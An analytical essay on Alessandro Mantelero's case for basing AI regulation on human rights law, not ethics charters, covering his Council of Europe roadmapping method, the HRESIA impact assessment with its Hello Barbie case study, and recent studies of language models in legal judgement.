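# Alessandro Mantelero's case for human rights rather than ethics as the basis of AI regulation

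## The spread of AI ethics charters and Mantelero's objections, to early 2020

Alessandro Mantelero is an associate professor of private law and of law and technology at the Polytechnic University of Turin. He was also a scientific expert on data protection and AI for the Council of Europe from 2016 to 2022, according to the OECD profile *Alessandro Mantelero*. In those years, governments, companies and expert groups published scores of ethical principles for AI. Mantelero came to think these principles were a poor foundation for regulation. He thinks regulation should be based on human rights law, with ethics as a complement.

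### The legal terms

Human rights law binds states to protect rights such as privacy, fair trial and non-discrimination. It consists of treaties and the court rulings that interpret them. The central treaty in Europe is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council of Europe drafted in 1950. The Council is separate from the European Union and larger, with 47 member states in 2020, including every EU member. A person who believes a state has violated the Convention can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts, and the state must comply with the judgment.

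A binding instrument, such as a treaty or statute, creates legal duties for those it covers. A non-binding instrument, also known as soft law, is a recommendation, guideline or declaration by an official body that creates no such duties. It can still matter a good deal, since officials often use these texts to explain what an older treaty requires in a new situation. An ethics charter is a voluntary list of principles for AI, and almost anyone can issue one, including companies, professional associations, ministries and expert panels. A company that ignores its own charter may damage its reputation, but courts usually cannot enforce the charter.

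### Europe's turn to ethics

In *Regulating AI within the Human Rights Framework*, Mantelero (2020) identifies the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, as the first body to press the ethical side of data use. In 2018 the Supervisor's ethics advisory group argued that ethics would allow a "return to the spirit" of data protection law. The group was addressing a real gap in that law, which mostly gives individuals rights over data about themselves, whereas systems that learn from large datasets sort people into groups. This sorting can harm a neighbourhood or a type of customer even when no one in it has a clear complaint about their own data.

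The European Commission then appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand what a system does and why. It drew seven requirements from these principles: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and non-discrimination, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability (Sartor 2020, *Artificial intelligence and human rights*).

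The guidelines were voluntary, yet they were not free-floating ethics. The group derived its four principles from the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is binding law. Fanny Hidvegi, who sat on the group for the digital rights organisation Access Now, and a colleague, Daniel Leufer, thought this would make a later move to regulation easier. Their post, Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, was otherwise critical. The Commission had given business representatives a majority and civil society a handful of seats, and the group had written at length about the "ethical" part of trustworthiness while leaving out the "lawful" part, beyond a reminder that AI systems must respect existing law. The group's defence was speed. It wanted to inform a fast-moving debate and did not intend the guidelines to replace regulation, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines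 emphasize “ethics” over human rights?*

Google, Microsoft and IBM published their own AI principles, and other companies set up ethics boards. Others turned to human rights and legislation. In May 2018 human rights advocates issued the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. In September 2019 the Council of Europe created CAHAI, a committee to study whether AI needed a legal framework based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Commission also began to plan legislation, in a white paper of February 2020. Mantelero then described the committee and the white paper together as a rebalancing of the debate.

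### What the charters contained

For CAHAI, the bioethics researchers Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena mapped the charters that existed by early 2020. Their study is a chapter in the committee's compilation, by Ben-Israel, Cerdio and colleagues (2020), *Towards Regulation of AI Systems*. They searched existing inventories of AI guidelines, the websites of 45 leading AI companies and the open web. They kept written documents that laid down principles for AI, from companies, research institutions, national agencies and non-governmental organisations, and excluded legislation and anything from intergovernmental bodies. Then they coded the texts by hand and ran automated keyword searches as a supplement. (They call the whole collection "soft law", a wider use of the term than the one above.)

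The search found 116 documents, nearly 94% of them from 2016 or later, with a peak in 2018. Most came from outside industry. Government agencies issued 39, academic and research bodies 28, and non-governmental organisations 13, while companies and their alliances issued 36.

| Principle | Documents (of 116) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 101 | explainability, disclosure |
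| Justice and fairness | 97 | equality, non-discrimination, remedy, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 84 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 79 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 74 | personal information, confidentiality |
| Beneficence | 58 | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 48 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trustworthiness | 41 | trust |
| Sustainability | 20 | environment, energy |
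| Dignity | 20 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 10 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, though the first five each appeared in well over half. Ienca and Vayena found less agreement on what the principles meant. On transparency, companies tended to emphasize technical methods for explaining a model's output, while data protection authorities stressed audits. (The chapter's closing discussion instead attributes the preference for technical fixes to public bodies, which contradicts its own detailed findings.) On fairness, some documents called for more diverse training data and others for a right to challenge decisions. Some of these demands conflicted. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. It remained unclear which principle should prevail in such cases and who should enforce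 the result.

Only 62 of the 116 documents explicitly called for respect for human rights or warned against violating them.

### Mantelero's objections

Mantelero's introduction to the 2020 chapter does not cite this mapping, so the figures can serve as an outside check on what it asserts.

One of Mantelero's objections is that participants in the ethics debate sometimes confused ethical principles with fundamental rights, and sometimes renamed principles that human rights law already contained. The table supports this, since it lists non-discrimination, remedy and redress, which are established legal terms, under an ethical heading. Mantelero later explained that this can cause practical harm, because a company that sees data governance or product safety on a list of ethical principles may not realise that the law already requires it and attaches consequences to a breach. The objection applies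 less easily to the EU expert group, which said openly that its principles came from the Charter.

Mantelero also finds the theory behind the charters unclear. Philosophers disagree about what makes an act right. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, might accept face recognition in a railway station if it prevents enough crime, while someone who starts from duties might reject it regardless. A charter that asks for "ethical AI" without choosing between such positions leaves the choice to whoever applies it. OpenGlobalRights makes the same point, quoting the expert group's admission that fairness has "many different interpretations". The best support for this objection comes from Ienca and Vayena, who found disagreement about how to interpret the principles, why they mattered, to whom they applied and how to carry them out.

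Mantelero also calls the under-representation of non-Western ethics an intrinsic limit of a purely ethical approach. In the mapping, the United States and the United Kingdom account for about 40% of the documents, and no African or South American country appears as an issuer. The search itself was biased, however, because the seven languages the researchers could read were all European, so they may well have missed documents in Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. Language is a weaker explanation for the absence of most of South America, since Spanish was one of the seven.

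The objection that matters most for Mantelero's own project is that transparency, accountability and human oversight, which so many charters list, remain abstract until someone works out what they require in a particular setting. Mantelero makes this argument in a report for the CAHAI compilation and calls that work contextualisation, meaning the restatement of a general legal principle as a specific requirement for AI in a given field. The law has often done some of it already. Ienca and Vayena point out that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, specifies what an organisation must tell people about its use of their data, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes transparency duties in the United States. The charters typically called for transparency without mentioning any such rule. Mantelero says that a list of human rights can be just as empty, and warns that a rights approach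 must not shrink to "a repetition of general principles".

The last issue is who benefits. In the 2020 introduction, Mantelero briefly mentions ethics washing, the use of ethical commitments to look responsible while avoiding legal regulation, as a danger that came with the new focus on ethics. He notes in the abstract that the choice between ethics and rights is not neutral as regards "underlying interests". Later writing states more bluntly that self-regulation costs companies less than law does and that they can fit it more easily to their own values.

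Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) make a full argument in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*. They argue that technology firms compete in global markets where the first to arrive often takes most of the gains, so it is naive to expect these firms to keep voluntary promises that slow them down. As evidence they cite a British parliamentary committee's account of Facebook's repeated failure to honour its public commitments. They also cite Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, who called the industry's ethics initiatives a "genius move" for delaying work on the law. This evidence shows that voluntary commitments are weak, but not that companies wrote charters in order to block legislation. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna themselves note that Microsoft had asked states to regulate face recognition. The case for binding rules does not depend on showing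 bad faith, because charters are no easier to enforce when companies write them sincerely.

### What human rights law offers, and what ethics adds

Mantelero's case for human rights has three parts and goes back to an earlier article, Mantelero (2018), *AI and Big Data*. Human rights supply a universal vision of common values. Some sectors already have their own rules, such as the Council of Europe's treaties on data protection and biomedicine. Regional courts have also spent decades deciding what the rights mean in concrete disputes.

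The courts' contribution is clearest where rights conflict, which is where the charters gave least help. Yeung and colleagues use the example of Article 10 of the European Convention, on freedom of expression. A state may restrict expression only if the law provides for the restriction, if it serves one of the purposes named in the article (such as national security, health or the rights of others), and if it is necessary in a democratic society, meaning it goes no further than the purpose requires. If a state obliged social media companies to remove certain posts with AI filters, a court would ask whether a clear statute authorises this, which of the listed purposes it serves, and whether a narrower filter would do. Past judgments guide each answer, whereas a charter that lists both "freedom" and "non-maleficence" gives an engineer no comparable guidance.

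In the 2020 chapter, Mantelero still credits the ethics debate with raising the question of whether highly invasive predictive systems are socially acceptable. A system may comply with every law and still raise questions about the kind of society people want: how much power its operators should hold, whom it leaves out, and whether a technology should be introduced merely because it can be. Courts do not normally settle these questions, so Mantelero gives ethics a "pivotal role" as a complement to rules centred on human rights. In the 2018 article, Mantelero had already sketched an impact assessment that covers rights, ethics and social effects together.

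### Are human rights really more universal?

In his report for CAHAI, Mantelero argues that only the human rights framework can provide a universal reference for AI regulation, because ethics depends more on context and contains many competing theories.

Human rights are not "universal" in the sense that all states accept the same legal duties. In 2020 China had signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States had signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Yeung and colleagues, who share Mantelero's conclusion, concede that governments differ considerably in how far they make human rights legally enforceable. "Universal" can also mean that every human being holds these rights, but that is a moral ideal, and many ethical theories claim the same reach.

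Disputes over content are at least as common in law as in ethics. Sartor observes that experts and judges within a single legal system disagree about what rights imply. On this account, people in both fields mostly accept the same values but disagree about their relative weight, such as how to balance privacy against security. The mapping of charters is consistent with this, since the themes of privacy and fairness varied least between regions.

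In later work, Mantelero replies that although national laws make rights vary from place to place, treaties, regional courts and a shared legal doctrine limit the variation, so rights remain clearer and more stable than ethical values. This comparative claim is more defensible than universality, but the bodies that do most to stabilise human rights are regional, and there is no world court of human rights. The widest instruments therefore have the weakest enforcement, while Strasbourg's detailed case law binds only European states. Mantelero has since acknowledged that dependence on the European courts makes European models of AI regulation hard to export. Neither the 2020 introduction nor the opening argument of the CAHAI report answers the objection that uneven ratification undermines universality.

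### Do they bind companies?

Sartor notes that obligations under international law may fall only or mainly on states and other institutions, and most advanced AI comes from private firms. A human rights treaty normally reaches a firm through national law. The treaty obliges the state to protect a right, and the state passes a law that binds the firm. Without such a law, the firm may be as free to ignore the treaty as it is to ignore its own charter. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies directly and call for due diligence and remedies, but they are not binding.

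The 2020 introduction has no separate section on this problem, but its proposal implies an answer. Mantelero wants new AI rules that build on the treaties and fill the gaps left by drafters who wrote before modern AI. Those rules would apply the treaties' principles to firms. In later work, Mantelero also accepts that the Guiding Principles have had limited impact. The objection therefore counts against the view that existing human rights law is enough, which Mantelero does not hold. It does, however, weaken the contrast between human rights and ethics in countries that are unlikely to legislate.

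### Does applying rights take ethical judgement?

Sartor's article does not discuss Mantelero, but it can be used to support a deeper objection to his position. Following the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, Sartor treats human rights as primarily ethical demands, only some of which belong in law. Rights can also conflict. When a health authority uses AI to trace the contacts of infected people, more protection for health may mean less privacy, and someone has to decide how to balance the two. The legal test of proportionality sets the order of the questions to be considered, but not how much weight each right should get. If judges draw on ethical values to decide this, then ethics is already part of human rights law and cannot be only an addition to it.

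Mantelero has since answered this argument, accepting that ethical values influence courts when they balance rights and that human rights have ethical roots. But he argues that legislation and case law have given those values a definite form. Regulators can work with that form but not with ethical values in general. This seems right as a point about drafting rules, but it leaves open how a regulator should handle a new kind of system on which no court has ruled, a common situation with AI.

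Mantelero sees confusion in ethical documents that borrow the language of rights. Sartor tells fellow lawyers not to worry about this mixture of meanings, because it enriches the debate as long as people can separate the meanings when precision matters. But the two agree on the consequence for policy. Sartor holds that law and ethics cannot substitute for each other, and that society needs law wherever only coercion can stop an abuse. He still leaves room for ethics beyond the law. For example, a platform may have an ethical duty to counter all online hate speech, but its legal duty should cover only extreme cases, because a broader one would threaten free speech.

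### A parallel argument

Yeung and colleagues reached much the same position as Mantelero a year earlier, and cite his 2018 article on impact assessment. They too rely on shared standards, a settled way of resolving conflicts and institutions that can enforce the outcome. Their tone is harsher, and they describe the principles in most charters as "plucked out of the air". They also treat human rights as the best available content for AI ethics, covering many but not all of its concerns, whereas Mantelero keeps ethics separate as a second layer for questions the law does not settle.

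The larger difference is in their proposals. Yeung and colleagues start with the design and oversight of AI systems. They want developers to consider human rights at every stage of design, consult the people affected when the risks are high, and keep records that others can audit, all under an independent regulator with legal powers to investigate and punish. Mantelero starts by asking what rules for AI the treaties already contain.

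## The 2020 method for deriving AI rules from human rights treaties

Mantelero presented the roadmapping method, his procedure for deriving AI rules from existing human rights instruments, in two 2020 texts. One, a report for CAHAI dated 15 June, covers data protection, health, democracy and justice, and forms Chapter III of the December compilation by Ben-Israel and colleagues. The other, his chapter in the *European Yearbook on Human Rights*, covers only data protection and health but explains the choice of method more fully.

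Both texts start from the problem that the treaties bind states but were not written with modern AI in mind, while the newer documents that deal with AI are not binding. By 2020, lawyers and officials had responded by reinterpreting older law, for instance by arguing over how far the GDPR requires an explanation of automated decisions, and by issuing guidelines that applied treaty principles to AI. Mantelero wanted to build binding rules on this work without writing a new code for every activity that AI affects. For example, he saw no need to change the protections for medical research participants in the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine.

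### The steps

The Yearbook chapter has four steps:

1. Mapping: collect the binding instruments in a field, along with the non-binding texts that apply them.
2. Identification: pick out the principles that bear on AI, and note the problems that existing law leaves open.
3. Contextualisation: restate each principle as a requirement for AI in that field.
4. Harmonisation: compare the fields to see which principles can become common rules and which must stay specific to one field.

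The CAHAI report merges the first two steps and so has three stages, but the work is the same.

Mantelero goes field by field because the treaties are organized that way. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had instead taken each right and asked how AI might affect it, an approach he thinks is harder to turn into legislation. Lawmakers have already worked out much of what privacy means in a hospital through rules on consent, confidentiality and genetic data, and a drafter who starts from privacy in general may duplicate or overlook those rules. Starting from the treaties also reveals areas they cover only in part, where the drafter has to decide whether to extend a principle from another field or develop a new one.

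### The survey of February 2020

Mantelero began the mapping for CAHAI by surveying the Council of Europe's units between 12 and 28 February 2020. He asked open-ended questions about the instruments each unit worked with, the uses of AI that affected its field, which principles should guide regulation and which were missing.

Non-discrimination came up most often, with 15 mentions, followed by diversity, inclusion and pluralism (13), privacy and data protection (11), transparency (9) and equality (8). Accountability had only 3. In the ethics charters, by contrast, transparency came first and responsibility was near the top. Mantelero concluded that the three leading principles would be the main focus of future regulation.

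The survey's numbers are too unreliable to support strong conclusions. Mantelero warns that the units used overlapping categories and answered at different levels of detail. In the annex to the CAHAI report, the entries for justice and for democracy also contain the same nine items, word for word, including the independence of judges, so some respondents may have copied a template. The long list of instruments the survey produced was more useful.

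### From a treaty article to a rule

Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention places the interests and welfare of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. Mantelero derives from it a principle he calls the primacy of the human being. He sees economic and geopolitical competition as the source of pressure on this principle in AI, so he restates it to say that the drive for better performance and efficiency must not override people's interests and welfare.

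Mantelero applies this to the development of AI as well as its use. A regulator would have to rule out systems that violate rights and systems whose makers violated rights in building them. A cancer detector trained on unlawfully obtained patient records would fail this test no matter how accurate it was.

Mantelero then looks for the same principle in data protection. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty as modernised in 2018, does not state it, but he infers it from the preamble's reference to human dignity and from a later recommendation on health data, which states that processing must "serve the data subject". He therefore treats the principle as common to both fields.

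The resulting rule is still too abstract for a developer to tell how much harm counts as overriding someone's welfare. Other articles of the Oviedo Convention lead to more specific rules. Article 11 prohibits discrimination on grounds of genetic heritage, and Mantelero extends this to any discrimination based on predictions of future health. This would bar an employer from using a model to reject applicants likely to fall ill. Article 10 gives patients a right to information about their health and a right not to know it. He applies both rights to AI health applications, except where a patient's wish not to know would seriously endanger the health of others.

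### Transparency in four fields

In data protection, transparency supports individual choice. Drawing on Convention 108+, Mantelero proposes that people should know when they are dealing directly with an AI system and receive understandable information about its purpose and effects, so that they can challenge a result that harms them. They should also receive, on request, the reasoning behind an AI-based decision applied to them. He admits that complex and changing models make this difficult, and that explaining a decision to one person does not address effects on groups. He expects more of public bodies, whose algorithms should vary less because these bodies must treat people equally.

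A patient's consent to treatment means less when the treatment relies on an opaque system. Mantelero therefore turns to beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good. When an AI-based treatment is too complex for consent to be its only basis, he makes the patient's best interest the main criterion. This is a large step because it moves part of the decision away from the patient, and he does not specify who should make that part instead.

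No treaty is dedicated to democracy, so Mantelero works from general provisions, such as the right to take part in public affairs in Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and from a 2009 Council of Europe recommendation on electronic democracy. In this area, transparency protects the democratic process as a whole. If a city uses AI to sort residents' proposals, every resident has an interest in how the system selects what others see, even those who never post anything. He asks for clear, current information about the system's logic, in a form that people with disabilities can use, and for transparent contracts when private companies supply the software. Open-source code can help the public oversee the most critical systems. For political advertising, he wants AI systems to use criteria that are open to audit and equal for all parties.

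Judges would have to disclose which decisions depend on AI and how its results contributed to their arguments, because the principle of equality of arms requires that each side have a fair chance to present its case. In policing, however, Mantelero accepts that full disclosure could undermine the deterrent effect of tools that predict crime. Audits and oversight by independent authorities could replace full disclosure there.

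A single transparency clause would work badly for these cases. Requiring publication everywhere would expose police methods, while accepting confidential audits everywhere would deprive litigants of information they need to contest a judgment.

### Common ground and the proposed treaty

The Yearbook chapter ends with a table that pairs the principles from its two fields:

| Data protection | Health |
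|---|---|
| Primacy of the human being | Primacy of the human being |
| Data protection and information about data processing | Private life and right to information |
| Digital literacy, education and training; accountability | Professional standards |
| Transparency and intelligibility | Right to information |
| Precaution and risk management; algorithm vigilance | Beneficence; non-discrimination; equitable access |
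| Role of experts | Role of experts |
| Participation and democratic oversight | Public debate |
| No counterpart | Acceptability (respect for medical ethics and culture) |
| Data minimisation and data quality | No counterpart |

"Algorithm vigilance" means monitoring a system continuously, as is done with medicines. Only primacy and the role of experts have the same name in both columns. Some pairs, such as risk management and equitable access, match only loosely, and Mantelero gives no test for when two principles count as shared. Human control is missing from the table, although Mantelero derives it for data protection in the chapter and the CAHAI report lists human oversight among the common principles.

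When democracy and justice are included, only four principles remain common to all the fields: primacy of the human being, individual self-determination, non-discrimination and human oversight. Others belong to one field, such as judicial independence, or change meaning between fields, such as transparency. Mantelero concludes that only partial harmonisation is achievable. He proposes a binding instrument with general provisions for the common principles and sectoral provisions for the rest. Non-binding texts for each sector would add detail and leave room to respond to new technology.

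He also borrows two procedures from existing law. Convention 108+ and the GDPR require organisations to assess risks themselves and consult a supervisory authority if a high risk remains. He would extend this to AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. The second procedure comes from EU rules on medical devices, under which manufacturers assess the least risky devices themselves, while the most dangerous need authorisation before sale. Mantelero thinks a similar scale could work for AI, though he warns that AI products are harder to classify because they vary so much.

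The Yearbook chapter suggests bans on AI technologies developed in ways inconsistent with human dignity, human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whereas the CAHAI report uses the more cautious phrase "specific limitations". Neither names a technology to ban. The nearest candidate is software that predicts which individuals will commit crimes. Mantelero finds that it poses a high risk to the presumption of innocence and that the evidence of benefits does not outweigh that risk, but he asks only for careful consideration.

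### Weaknesses of the method

Apart from the United Nations treaties, most of the instruments in the annex to the CAHAI report come from the Council of Europe or the EU. The annex includes neither the American Convention on Human Rights nor the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. This is a sensible basis for a European treaty but a weak one for the universal reference that Mantelero wants human rights to provide. Even within Europe, some of the treaties did not apply everywhere. In 2020, Convention 108+ was not yet in force, and neither Germany nor the United Kingdom had signed the Oviedo Convention.

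Much of the material specific to AI comes from non-binding texts. Convention 108+ directly supports the right to know the reasoning behind a decision, but for the precautionary approach, expert committees and algorithm vigilance, Mantelero relies mainly on such texts, above all the Council of Europe's 2019 guidelines on AI and data protection. He had written a preliminary study for those guidelines, so here he is partly drawing on his own earlier advice. Official guidelines can legitimately help interpret a treaty, but the claim to derive AI rules from binding law is stronger for the general principles than for the detailed requirements.

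Some of the sources have titles that present them as ethics documents, including the European Ethical Charter on AI in judicial systems, by a Council of Europe commission, and a 2018 declaration on ethics by data protection commissioners. Mantelero replies that the judicial charter largely concerns principles already found in international law. That is a fair answer, but it would also apply to the EU expert group's ethics guidelines.

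The report also covers a narrow range of fields. Mantelero chose data protection and health partly because they overlap, so the common ground he found between them is weak evidence that the method works in general. Democracy and justice are a harder test because neither has its own treaty, and he acknowledges that he could derive fewer specific rules there. The survey had pointed to many other areas, including employment, education and housing. Its entry for the European Social Charter, a treaty on social rights, called for mandatory human oversight of AI-assisted welfare decisions and protection against destitution caused by them, but the report does not develop either into a rule.

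Mantelero gives the least attention to conflicts between principles. The survey entry for democracy listed the balance between rights such as access to information and private life as a missing principle, and it is still largely missing at the end of the report. He asks developers both to minimise personal data and to avoid bias, aims that conflict here as they did in the ethics charters. He refers to proportionality in places, especially on policing, but harmonisation compares principles without ranking them. A drafter therefore gets little more help with these conflicts than the charters gave, except that courts have an established test for settling them later.

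### What AI can and cannot do in court

The justice section of the CAHAI report also depends on beliefs about AI that were common in 2020. Mantelero wrote that machine-learning systems find patterns in legal data but cannot perform legal reasoning. He thought they would struggle with general clauses (open standards such as reasonableness) because text mining could not supply knowledge of how lawyers interpret them. He therefore wanted to confine AI decisions to routine, fact-based cases and keep humans in charge wherever a court must weigh values.

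This is out of date as a general statement about capability. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner gave an April 2026 lecture describing experiments on choice of law, the rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a case. In them, AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

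*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the facts of recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model nearly always covered the four steps of the Court's method (interference, lawfulness, legitimate aim and proportionality), even without instructions on that method. Three law students rated the thoroughness of these steps 3.95 out of 5 on average, and 4.45 when the model had an expert's instructions. Raina and colleagues still judged the analyses "structurally complete but substantively shallow". The model predicted the outcome correctly in 77 to 82% of 22 cases, but answering "violation" every time would have scored 77%. The best result was only one case better, which is too little to show skill at prediction. OpenAI released a newer model before the study ended.

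Recent research on open standards goes against Mantelero's view. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that language models, properly used, are better than current methods at establishing what people consider reasonable, and reliable enough to justify careful use in legal practice. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites initial evidence that chatbots share some of the concepts people use in legal decisions.

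Studies of AI in legal drafting and examinations have produced mixed results. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents rated judgments drafted by chatbots above human drafts on key dimensions, although a well-drafted judgment can still be wrong. Mantelero had warned that legal AI built for the English-speaking market would work less well in other languages. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives this some support. Models attempting the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal invented material, cited the wrong provisions and argued weakly, but the study tested 2025 models and did not isolate the effect of language.

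His distinction between routine and value-laden cases has held up better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated a war crimes appeal, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, even when the researchers prompted it to act more like a human judge. But this result challenges another of Mantelero's claims, that AI lacks the impartiality the treaties demand of courts. A defendant's likeability should not decide an appeal, and in that respect the model was more impartial than the judges.

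Several of Mantelero's arguments do not depend on how capable AI is. If courts had to use AI and the government chose the tools, the government could indirectly influence judgments and so threaten judicial independence. The danger remains even if judges are free to reject the result, because people tend to accept a convenient recommendation, and would probably do so more readily if the tool were more accurate. Secret software also makes a trial less fair, even when its output is correct, because the losing side cannot examine what it needs to contest.

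American lawyers have raised related concerns. Posner argues that judges belong to an institutional structure that would be hard to replicate, and that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces an opinion in which a federal appeals court discussed the subject. The court quoted Senator Grassley's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public must not think federal judges outsource their work.

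Mantelero's rule that judges should disclose their use of AI has become more pressing. Posner cited surveys in which most US federal judges reported some use of AI tools, and expects judges to rely on them more, without always acknowledging it.

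## The place left for ethics, from the 2018 model to the 2022 book

The roadmapping method produces rules for AI in general or for a whole field. A company with a particular product still has to find out how the product may affect people's rights, and even if the product is lawful, the company may wonder whether to sell it. Mantelero addresses both problems with HRESIA, the human rights, ethical and social impact assessment. Its central part is a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), used to examine how one system may affect each right and how to reduce the harm. He adds a second assessment to check whether a lawful system fits the values of the community it affects.

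### From a blend to two stages

*Beyond Data* (Mantelero, 2022) traces the model to PESIA, a privacy, ethical and social impact assessment from an EU research project that began in 2017. The legal part of PESIA dealt mainly with data protection. When Mantelero presented it at a UN workshop in Geneva in 2018, Joe Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, encouraged him to consider human rights more broadly.

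The 2018 article set out the first version of HRESIA, with a questionnaire for the organisation to complete and an expert committee for harder cases. Mantelero concentrated on why existing assessments were inadequate and did not draft the questions. In practice, the GDPR's data protection impact assessment tended to cover little beyond data quality and security. Social and ethical impact assessments were so broad that a firm with many data projects could hardly use them.

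Mantelero included ethics partly because human rights law mostly protects individuals, and its bans on discrimination were written around familiar grounds such as race, sex and religion. He gives an example affecting night workers, who are not a traditional protected group. The insurer Progressive required drivers to install a monitoring device to get its best rates, and the system counted late-night driving against them. This could raise costs for people on low incomes, who are more likely to work night shifts.

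In this first version, ethical and social values were part of the rights assessment. They helped to interpret rights in a local context and made explicit the value judgements that courts and data protection authorities often leave unstated.

In *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)*, Mantelero and Esposito (2021) separate ethics from human rights more than the 2018 model did. They treat ethics as a complement to human rights and object to using it as the backdrop for those rights. One worry, as with the charters, is that firms may mistake legal duties for optional ones. Ethical assessment also has no fixed legal standard. It is discretionary and draws on the values of a given community, which may have to choose between several options that all respect rights. Mixing it with the HRIA could let local preferences weaken a right.

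The 2022 book gives each part its own chapter and drops the questionnaire from the ethical and social part. Mantelero thinks ethical and social judgements depend too heavily on context, so he relies on expert committees instead, drawing on experience in medicine and research.

### What 700 documents can show

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) needs a list of rights to check. Mantelero and his colleague Maria Samantha Esposito took theirs from the work of data protection authorities, which had dealt with intrusive uses of data for decades. Esposito collected more than 700 decisions, guidelines and other documents from 1994 to 2020. They came from the authorities of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and from the European bodies that bring them together. She searched by type of device, place and data, such as video surveillance, workplaces and biometrics. After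 discarding repetitive cases, she had 350 documents, of which 100 were Italian and only 20 German.

She found eight groups of rights and values at stake: dignity, non-discrimination, personal identity, physical and mental integrity, self-determination, freedom of expression and thought, freedom of assembly, and confidential communications. In one Italian case, workers needed written coupons to leave their posts for the toilet. In another, someone had collected data identifying people at a trade union rally, which could discourage people from attending. These cases are good evidence that an assessment limited to privacy and bias would miss a lot.

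Mantelero and Esposito also claim the documents show that human rights already underpin decisions on data use, but the evidence for this is weaker. Esposito chose documents for their relevance to human rights, so they cannot show how often authorities rely on those rights. She found that authorities often argued from proportionality, necessity or transparency without developing the underlying right. In 2018 Mantelero had taken similar gaps in authorities' reasoning as a sign of unstated ethical and social values.

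Almost none of the decisions directly concerned AI, and the study uses them as a proxy. A list built from data protection cases is also likely to leave out rights that data protection authorities seldom handle, such as fair trial and social security. The list is a useful starting point for an HRIA, but an assessor would have to add to it.

### Rating a talking doll

Traditional human rights impact assessments deal with large projects and can take most of a year. The one for the Bisha mine in Eritrea started in July 2013 and reported in February 2014. Mantelero and Esposito wanted a version small enough for a single product, and tested it on Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll made by Mattel. A child pressed a button on the doll's belt and spoke, and software selected a reply from more than 8,000 scripted lines. Parents could listen to, share or delete the recordings. Mattel had already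 stopped selling the doll after concerns about its security, so Mantelero and Esposito reconstructed what its makers could have done.

The assessors first describe the product, the people it affects, the relevant law and the groups to consult. Then they rate the risk to each right, using four levels from low to very high, so that nobody can settle on a middle option:

- Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, the share of the relevant people who might suffer it.
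- Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to undo it.
- Overall impact combines likelihood and severity.

For privacy, Mantelero and Esposito rated probability high, because children talked to the doll at length and largely unsupervised, and exposure very high, because the risk applied to every user. Together these made likelihood very high. They rated gravity high, because young children might reveal sensitive information, and effort medium, because parents could erase recordings. Together these made severity medium. The overall impact was high.

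Freedom of thought was at stake because the doll's lines could convey values, as in "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". Parents have a right to guide their children's upbringing, but few would read all 8,000 of the doll's lines before buying it. The main safety risk was that hackers might speak to a child through the doll. The doll was easy to hack, but Mantelero and Esposito thought few people would have a reason to try.

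They then proposed changes and rated the doll again. Its AI functions would be off by default, and the script would avoid questions that led children to disclose personal information. Staff would not review conversations to improve the product. A more diverse team would write the lines, and parents could adjust the values those lines expressed. Stronger encryption and authentication would make hacking harder.

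| Right | Likelihood before | Severity before | Overall before | Likelihood after | Severity after | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Very high | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Psychological and physical safety | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

(The discussion of privacy puts the later likelihood at low, although the results table has medium. The overall impact is medium in either case.)

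The ratings are less exact than they look in the grid, because they rest on expert judgement. No parents or regulators took part, so Mantelero and Esposito had to infer their concerns from published reactions. The rating for safety stayed at medium, although hacking was one of the main reasons for the doll's withdrawal. Exposure is also an awkward measure for a model based on rights, because it lowers the rating of a harm that would be grave for a small number of children. A manufacturer also can't use the scales to determine how much remaining risk is acceptable.

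Mantelero and Esposito point out that the assessment would be completely different if Hello Barbie composed its answers from web searches. A toy that generates its replies with a language model is closer to that case than to the actual doll, and would need a new assessment.

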